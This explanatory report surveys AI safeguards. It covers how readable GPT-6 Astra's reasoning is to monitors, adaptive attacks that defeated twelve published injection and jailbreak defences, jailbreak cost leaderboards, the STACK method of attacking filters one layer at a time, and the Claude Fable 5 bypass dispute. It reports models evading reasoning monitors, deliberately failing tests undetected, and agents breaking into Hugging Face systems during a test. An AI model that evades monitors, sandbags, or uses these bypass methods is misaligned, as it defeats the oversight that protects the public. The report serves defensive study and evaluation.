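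All these figures are for GPT-6 Astra, and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could be easier or harder to monitor.

### Which warnings have come true

Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could lose this source of evidence in several ways. One was by training directly on the reasoning, and Google's analysis of the small training run supports that concern.

Another concern was that large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards results regardless of how the model reaches them, could make reasoning less readable. Results from Astra partly confirm this. Its control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not established why, though it is fairly confident that significant direct pressure on the reasoning was not responsible. It has found only that the increase goes along with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. UK AISI found that Astra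 writes in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning, though its reasoning is still generally understandable.

There is less evidence for indirect pressure, where training on something else changes the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. In a comparison of just two runs, the reasoning did not match the cheating in the run with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but it did in the run without the penalty. One possible explanation is that the original model would rarely write out a plan to cheat, so the penalty discouraged doing so.

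The position paper also warned about new architectures that reason in activations instead of words. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's increased control, so Astra's case does not confirm this warning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) still lists a move to less transparent forms of reasoning as one way the window for monitoring could narrow.

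Before Astra, models in general seemed to have limited control over their reasoning, and this was seen as reassuring, as in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had stronger control than any current model, but nobody noticed because the benchmark that measures it did not exist when Google released the model. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon resembles Astra in one respect: according to thezvi, its reasoning is readable by default, and it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

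Monitoring is harder still for outside testers, who often see only summaries of the reasoning. In UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long cybersecurity tasks.

*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it. OpenAI is less pessimistic, but says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is investigating whether future training can reverse the decline. It is also investigating whether monitors that read activations, or models trained to confess misbehaviour, could make up for what the written reasoning no longer reveals.

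## Testing safeguards against attackers who adapt

Monitoring GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became much less reliable when OpenAI told the model to evade it. Human attackers adapt too, and they have broken many defences that looked almost perfect against known attacks. Some developers have since made their models much harder to break, but none has shown that a determined expert will fail.

### Twelve defences that failed

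In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adapting their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Their automated attacks all repeat four steps: propose candidate texts, score how well each works, select the best, and use the results to propose better ones. The gradient attack calculates which changes to the text should help, which requires access to the model's weights. The reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks. The search attack imitates evolution by having a language model rewrite the most successful attempts so far. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

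For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. The table includes an earlier result for four of the defences.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Earlier result | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
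| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | – | Over 90% each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | – | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed every time |
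| Secret check | MELON | – | 95% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These additions can block a fixed list of attacks, but the researchers saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without them.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the data. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the design and 95% of the time when the attacker knew it fully, so keeping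 the design secret would have helped only a little.

People did even better than the programs. On a selected group of scenarios, the competition's participants together had a 100% success rate, compared with 69% for the search attack. That is the combined result for a large group, and one participant working alone would probably have done worse. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs find attacks far more reliably than people do. Automated attacks on text are slower and less dependable. One well-known method sends the model about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix of 20 tokens.

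These figures cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each original paper's tasks, so the tests differ in what counts as success. The attacker only had to make the model print a certain phrase to defeat StruQ, but had to obtain harmful answers to defeat Circuit Breakers. The search attack on the detectors also received their confidence scores, which real attackers rarely see. PIGuard did better than the other detectors under similar conditions, but its 71% cannot be compared with RPO's 98%. The figures also do not show how much effort a real attacker would need, because the researchers asked only whether an attacker with ample resources could succeed.

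None of the 12 safeguards in the study restricts an agent's actions from outside the model, as CaMeL does, and none is a probe. Three of the four detectors are small classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model far less capable than the models behind Constitutional Classifiers. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks, but the study did not include systems that can also close an attacker's account. The study is therefore strong evidence against the techniques it tested, but weaker evidence about the layered systems that protect the leading commercial models.

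### Progress in commercial models

Tests by government experts show that some of those layered systems have become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The newer model required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The attacks got the models to comply with 98% and 89% of harmful requests. The institute expects novices to need far longer than its experts did.

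One pair of models is too few to establish a general rate of progress, and biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. In another comparison by the institute, experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes to find one for a different kind of misuse of the same model. They needed 20 minutes for an open-weight model.

More capable models are not automatically better protected. The UK AI Security Institute analysed data from a public attack competition and found that differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the variation to how much effort each developer puts into its defences.

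By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and in 2026 it found another in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. According to The Decoder, this jailbreak took six hours to develop. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including those where the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

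### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

The effort that companies put in varies widely. The research non-profit FAR.AI showed this in July 2026 by running the same attacks on models from four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them, with more than 100 million combinations possible. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

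A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and then on 24 others, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
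|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

At these rates, someone combining techniques at random would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks far more often, 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, even though the red-teamer had not tailored them to either model. They mostly exposed the same weak points as the random ones, so a developer can use a low-effort random search to find where to start.

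Newer releases were not always safer. Expert combinations produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

The counts probably understate the problem, because the automated grader missed many successes. When people checked 600 of its judgements, they found that it had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If such errors were spread evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded as working on 75%. The two models with no recorded jailbreaks were judged the same way, so a combination that worked on half the requests would not have been counted.

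FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on these techniques. To meet it, a model must resist any known or easily found combination of them that would reliably produce usable help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard, which means they lacked protection that other developers already used. The standard's first version leaves out every attack that adjusts to the model's responses, so meeting it does not show that a model is secure. The results are for the models of July 2026, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

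### Two different results for GPT-5.6

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute found them for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that these jailbreaks worked in cybersecurity, often took only hours to develop, and let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. The two tests differed in several ways.

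| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several rounds before release | The week after release |
| Access | The exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | The ordinary interface for developers |
| Attacks | Developed by experts in response to what they saw | 1,500 fixed combinations |
| Reported result | Universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round | None in any of five domains |

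Access probably matters most. An ordinary user whose request fails sees only a refusal. The institute's testers could see which classifier had flagged a request and why the monitor had flagged it, so they could work out what to change after each failure. They could also keep adjusting an attack until it worked, whereas FAR.AI used fixed combinations regardless of how the model responded. The fixed attacks were also at a disadvantage because OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported before FAR.AI began.

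Definitions explain less of the difference. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on a set percentage of separate requests. A jailbreak that supports a long hacking task could miss that percentage without being a lesser achievement.

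OpenAI's safeguards also seem weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. On difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity ones. The test sets differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with where the institute found jailbreaks.

Both results can therefore be right. GPT-5.6 resists attacks that anyone can assemble with little effort from public sources, while experts with inside information can get past its cyber safeguards within hours. Neither test shows how long an expert without that information would need. The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

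OpenAI ran a far larger automated search, using more than 700,000 chip-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. The best universal jailbreak it found let the model solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the safeguards running. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

### Whether jailbreaks make a model less able

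An attack can get past the safeguards and still be of little use if it makes the model's answers much worse. Many jailbreaks disguise the request in a code or an elaborate story, which makes the task harder for the model. Under one attack, Claude Opus 4's score on a science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3%, and under another it fell to 49%. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If the loss were always this large, developers could count on it as extra protection.

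Newer models lose much less of their performance when jailbroken. In a May 2026 study at Anthropic, Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. One reason is that 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which more capable models are better at decoding.

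The loss also depends on the task. Across all the models, it was 12.0% on questions that mostly require recall and 21.8% on those that require the most reasoning. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 acting as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average. Small losses could add up over a long project. If each of 20 steps became 7.7% less likely to succeed, and the attacker could not recover from a failed step, the chance of completing all 20 would fall by about 80%.

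The average performance loss across many jailbreaks is the wrong figure for a safety argument, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces the model's performance least. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only about 2%. OpenAI's best universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 barely lowered performance even in CyberGym, where a task can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

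Zhu and colleagues may slightly understate the loss of capability, because they tried ten ways of wording the question for each jailbreak and reported the best score. A novice who cannot recognise a correct answer would not know which wording to trust, but could work around this by practising on harmless questions with known answers. The researchers' advice that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making a frontier model less capable therefore seems right.

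### What a failed attack proves

No test can prove a defence secure, so Nasr and colleagues ask only that a good defence survive a serious attempt to break it. A failed attempt is stronger evidence for the defence when the search for attacks was wider and cleverer.

If 0.3% of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be about 5%. FAR.AI's random search therefore makes it unlikely that more than about three in 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so many working ones could still exist. The calculation covers only combinations of those 67 techniques, and it cannot rule out a method that nobody has thought of.

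A successful attack gives an upper bound on the time or money needed to break a model, since an attacker with the same access and skill would need no more than the tester used. The institute's few hours of expert work are an upper bound for people with its unusual access. A failed attack gives a lower bound for one method, such as FAR.AI's $14,000.

### Why cost is a better measure than pass or fail

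A pass-or-fail test is of little use when experts eventually break every system they test. Both models in the institute's 40-fold comparison would have failed, although one took 10 minutes to break and the other took most of a working day. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that every frontier model can be broken for a price, and that it is more useful to ask whether the price is high enough to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. An amateur with $300 could afford the search on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a state could easily afford $14,000.

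Treating any jailbreak as a failure can also lead to an overreaction. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it suspended access for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company restored access worldwide about two weeks later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but an outsider can check it by giving the other models the same task. No universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was known at the time. Judging this case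 required knowing what the jailbreak gave attackers, which matters as much as how hard it was to find.

Cost figures also have weaknesses. FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its software, so its figures are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. That cost can also fall sharply once someone develops an automated method, as with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Hours of expert work are hard to convert into dollars of computing, and both can depend on how much the attacker can see.

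Making one model expensive to break also does little if another model with the same dangerous ability is cheap to break. FAR.AI concludes that overall security depends on the least protected frontier model that attackers can reach. The UK AI Security Institute still sees value in strong defences on the most capable models, even if less capable ones catch up later. Those defences can delay misuse, which gives others time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws before cheap models can exploit them. This works only while the best-protected models are also clearly the most capable.

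A ranking based on cost alone also leaves out refusals of harmless requests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report robustness in a standard form, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many more probably harmless requests than in any earlier release. After the Amazon report, it added a classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks later, and its cost figures do not include this disruption to ordinary users.

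## Combining safeguards and deciding whether to release

Every safeguard lets some attacks through, so developers use several at once, an approach called defence in depth. How much protection each extra safeguard adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the others and on what an attacker learns from each failure. To release a model, a developer has to argue that the safeguards together are good enough, which gets harder as models become more capable.

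### How layers add up

Suppose three layers each let through 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent. The share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%, so an attacker who tries attacks at random needs about 1,000 tries on average.

Now suppose that 1% of attacks get past all three layers, perhaps because the layers learned from similar examples, and that each layer still lets through 10% of attacks overall. The combined rate rises to about 1.1%, and the attacker needs only about 93 tries. Testing each layer alone would not reveal the difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says developers test their safeguards both singly and together, partly for this reason.

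OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two make fewer of the same mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 5.7% of the most severe biology requests unsafely, and the monitoring system missed 5.2% of dangerous biology conversations. The share of dangerous requests that would get past both depends heavily on how much these failures overlap. It would be about 0.3% if the failures were independent, but could be as high as 5.2% if both safeguards failed on the same requests. This range is only rough because the two test sets differ.

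### Attacking one layer at a time

The figure of 1,000 tries also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt. If the attacker can see which layer blocked it, they can work on that layer until something gets through, keep what worked and move on to the next. Each layer then takes about 10 tries, and all three take about 30. For *k* layers that each let through a share *p* of attacks, the average number of tries is

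1/*p*^*k* without this feedback, and *k*/*p* with it.

A fourth layer would raise the first number from 1,000 to 10,000, but the second only from 30 to 40.

FAR.AI tested this idea with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute by putting one filter before an open-weight model and another after it. Conventional attacks never succeeded on a set of questions about catastrophic misuse. STACK, a method that attacks each layer in turn, succeeded on 71% of the questions when the attackers could see which layer had blocked an attempt. When the team developed the attack on one system and used it on another that gave no such feedback, it succeeded 33% of the time.

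The filters were probably much smaller than commercial ones, and the team trained them less thoroughly than Anthropic trains its classifiers. But the team also let them flag up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in a commercial service. The 71% is therefore a poor guide to how often STACK would beat a commercial system. The gap between 0% and 71% is more informative because it shows how misleading a test can be when its attacks were not designed for layered safeguards.

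FAR.AI advises developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time. This is hard when users watch an answer appear word by word, because stopping midway reveals that the answer passed the first check. Making refusals identical can also conflict with being open with users. Anthropic tells people when a classifier has blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, which helps honest users understand what happened but also lets an attacker see which layer to work on.

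### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

Commercial systems have another advantage over FAR.AI's pipeline because they can act against attackers, as well as against their attacks. The main layers of safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, described in OpenAI's system card, build on those for GPT-5.6.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
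| Classifiers | They pause or block dangerous answers as the model writes them | Attacks unlike those in training |
| Misalignment monitor | It checks the agent's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task | Harm can occur before it intervenes |
| Account review | It looks for patterns of misuse and can restrict or ban a user | New or stolen accounts |
| Vetted access | It lets approved professionals do riskier work | Misuse of an approved account |
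| Testing and repair | Testers look for jailbreaks, and OpenAI blocks the ones they find | Jailbreaks that nobody reports |

A developer can accept a weaker layer if others make up for it. GPT-5.6 Sol handled severe biology requests slightly less safely than GPT-5.5, but it refused only 1.1% of harmless requests in advanced biology, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. Astra partly reversed this tradeoff, handling 99.8% of the severe requests safely and refusing 2.2% of the harmless ones.

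Account review makes repeated attempts harder. Suppose a developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts would use up about 100 accounts, while one who can attack each layer in turn would use up only about three. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account and how little the attacker can learn from each one.

When an account crosses a threshold for biological or cyber risk, OpenAI has several options short of a ban. It may review the account automatically or by hand, monitor it more closely, apply stricter limits or suggest that the user apply for vetted access. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool", because legitimate security work can look like an attack. Its threat model also includes users who split a harmful project across several accounts, each of which may look harmless.

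Vetted access gives defenders abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw is real) under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. For authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The standard safeguards therefore block a lot of useful work, and an approved account would be valuable to an attacker who stole it. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and keeps monitoring them.

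Before release, OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They were told which stage of the system had blocked them, so their failure is stronger evidence for the safeguards than the same failure by ordinary users. Testing continues after release, and OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to deal with new findings.

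### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The jailbreak dispute that took Fable 5 offline began soon afterward. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because a false alarm usually means the user gets a worse answer instead of no answer, Anthropic could make the classifiers very cautious.

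Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's conversational refusals, which does not switch off the separate classifiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

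The Amazon researchers' report had far larger consequences. Fable 5 had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies also contacted the government. The export controls that followed the next day covered both models and barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States.

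The two sides gave Axios different accounts of that day. A source at Anthropic said the government had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models without providing any details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. All eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5. Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin and says the technique only got requests of this kind past the classifiers. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders need a model to answer.

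A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said the government would not have acted if the company had promptly fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official argued that Mythos was more dangerous than other companies' models and that any model at its level should go through the government before release.

The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's assessment of how severe the bypass was, but it came after the suspension. Officials had to decide within a day whether a technique that found minor flaws might also find major ones, with no agreed scale for judging it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access returned on July 1. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how Anthropic later adjusted the model's biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests.

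### Rating and reporting jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
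- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

Reviewers score each question and add up the scores to get a level. They can raise this level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the technique in the Amazon report would probably have received that rating.

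A jailbreak's rating can also change over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated highly then if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its own, very similar draft. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Two measure severity (how much capability the jailbreak adds and how widely it works), and two measure likelihood (how easy it is to use and to discover). The total determines a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

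Adding scores can hide important differences between jailbreaks. A powerful, broad jailbreak that only specialists could find and use might score 3 + 3 + 0 + 0, or 6. A much weaker one that most people could find and use might score 1 + 1 + 2 + 2, which is also 6. The draft reduces this problem by using the capability score to set lower and upper limits on the rating.

A shared scale still leaves open who should apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade reports about their own models, usually by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to play the reports down. OpenAI and Anthropic pay bug bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign agreements not to publish their findings without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards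 pays nothing but lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing. Other leading developers had no comparable programme as of August 2026. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, alert every affected developer and allow publication after a fixed period. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in the subject. But the proposal has a good precedent in CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

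### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Most leading developers decide on release in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They first test whether the model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, they judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident, held back certain larger runs for longer, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. An internal advisory group then reviewed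 a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

This process leaves the final judgement to the company that wants to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

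A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It makes a decision about release easier to challenge. The simplest argument for an AI model is that it cannot cause the harm in question. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to show instead that the model will not use it and that safeguards will stop people who try to. Each safety method would have to support a specific claim in the argument.

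| Method | What a safety case needs to establish |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Users cannot cheaply restore the missing knowledge, and the model cannot work it out |
| Trained refusals | They hold over many attempts by attackers who adapt to this model |
| Restrictions on agents | The rules cover every seriously harmful action, and the labels on data are correct |
| Formal proofs | The specification and the world model include the relevant hazards |
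| Classifiers and probes | They catch attacks that get past the other layers |
| Account review | It stops attackers before they succeed, and they cannot easily return |
| Monitoring of reasoning | The model cannot do serious harm without revealing it in its reasoning |
| Interpretability | Auditors rarely miss a real fault, and they know how rarely |

Nobody can yet provide all of this evidence for a frontier model. The claims about reasoning and interpretability are especially hard to support, because GPT-6 Astra can deliberately fail tests without its monitor detecting it, and nobody has measured how often interpretability tools miss a fault.

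In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called the report the first thing like a safety case from a model developer. Anthropic also published an independent review by METR, which has reviewed later reports too.

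METR's reviews show how much an outsider with access to confidential material can add. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed that section of Anthropic's report in October and agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of their safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought Anthropic's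 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

A safety case that relies on models' limited ability weakens as the models improve, so the developer has to strengthen its other evidence at least as fast. METR's review and Anthropic's report both describe the situation in July 2026, and Anthropic has released several models since.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

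These opinions come from insiders whose evidence is not public, so they cannot show how dangerous the models are. They do suggest that the decision to release comes too late to be the only checkpoint. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face incident happened during a company's own testing. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use it, and monitors all internal work in which such a model uses tools.

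### What an organisation adopting a model can check

A hospital or bank that wants to use a frontier model cannot examine its training or repeat months of expert red-teaming. It can compare models using outside tests such as FAR.AI's, if they cover the version it plans to buy. The developer's system card may also state whether testers could adapt their attacks, what access they had and whether anyone retested the safeguards after fixes.

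The organisation should also check which safeguards apply to the interface it will use. OpenAI does not run Astra's misalignment monitor on its older Chat Completions interface. On the newer Responses interface, the monitor can send alerts about requests that keep no record of earlier ones, but it cannot link those requests together or pause the conversation. Business customers can have the alerts sent to their own security teams. A company that builds a product on the model can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one abusive user without restricting the whole product.

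An organisation can easily measure false alarms on its own work. If it runs 300 typical tasks and the safeguards block none of them, the true rate is probably below 1%. It should test complete agent tasks as well as single questions, and record which model answered, since a system like Fable 5's can pass a request to a weaker model.

The organisation has the most control over what its agents may do. It can remove permissions they do not need. It can also plant hostile instructions in test documents and check whether the agents follow them. Testers should change those instructions after each failed attempt, as a real attacker would.

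Finally, a company needs a plan for losing access to a model. Fable 5's users lost access within hours of the government's letter and did not get it back for more than two weeks. A company that had already tested its most important tasks on a second model could have switched to it that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check the nationality of people using AI.
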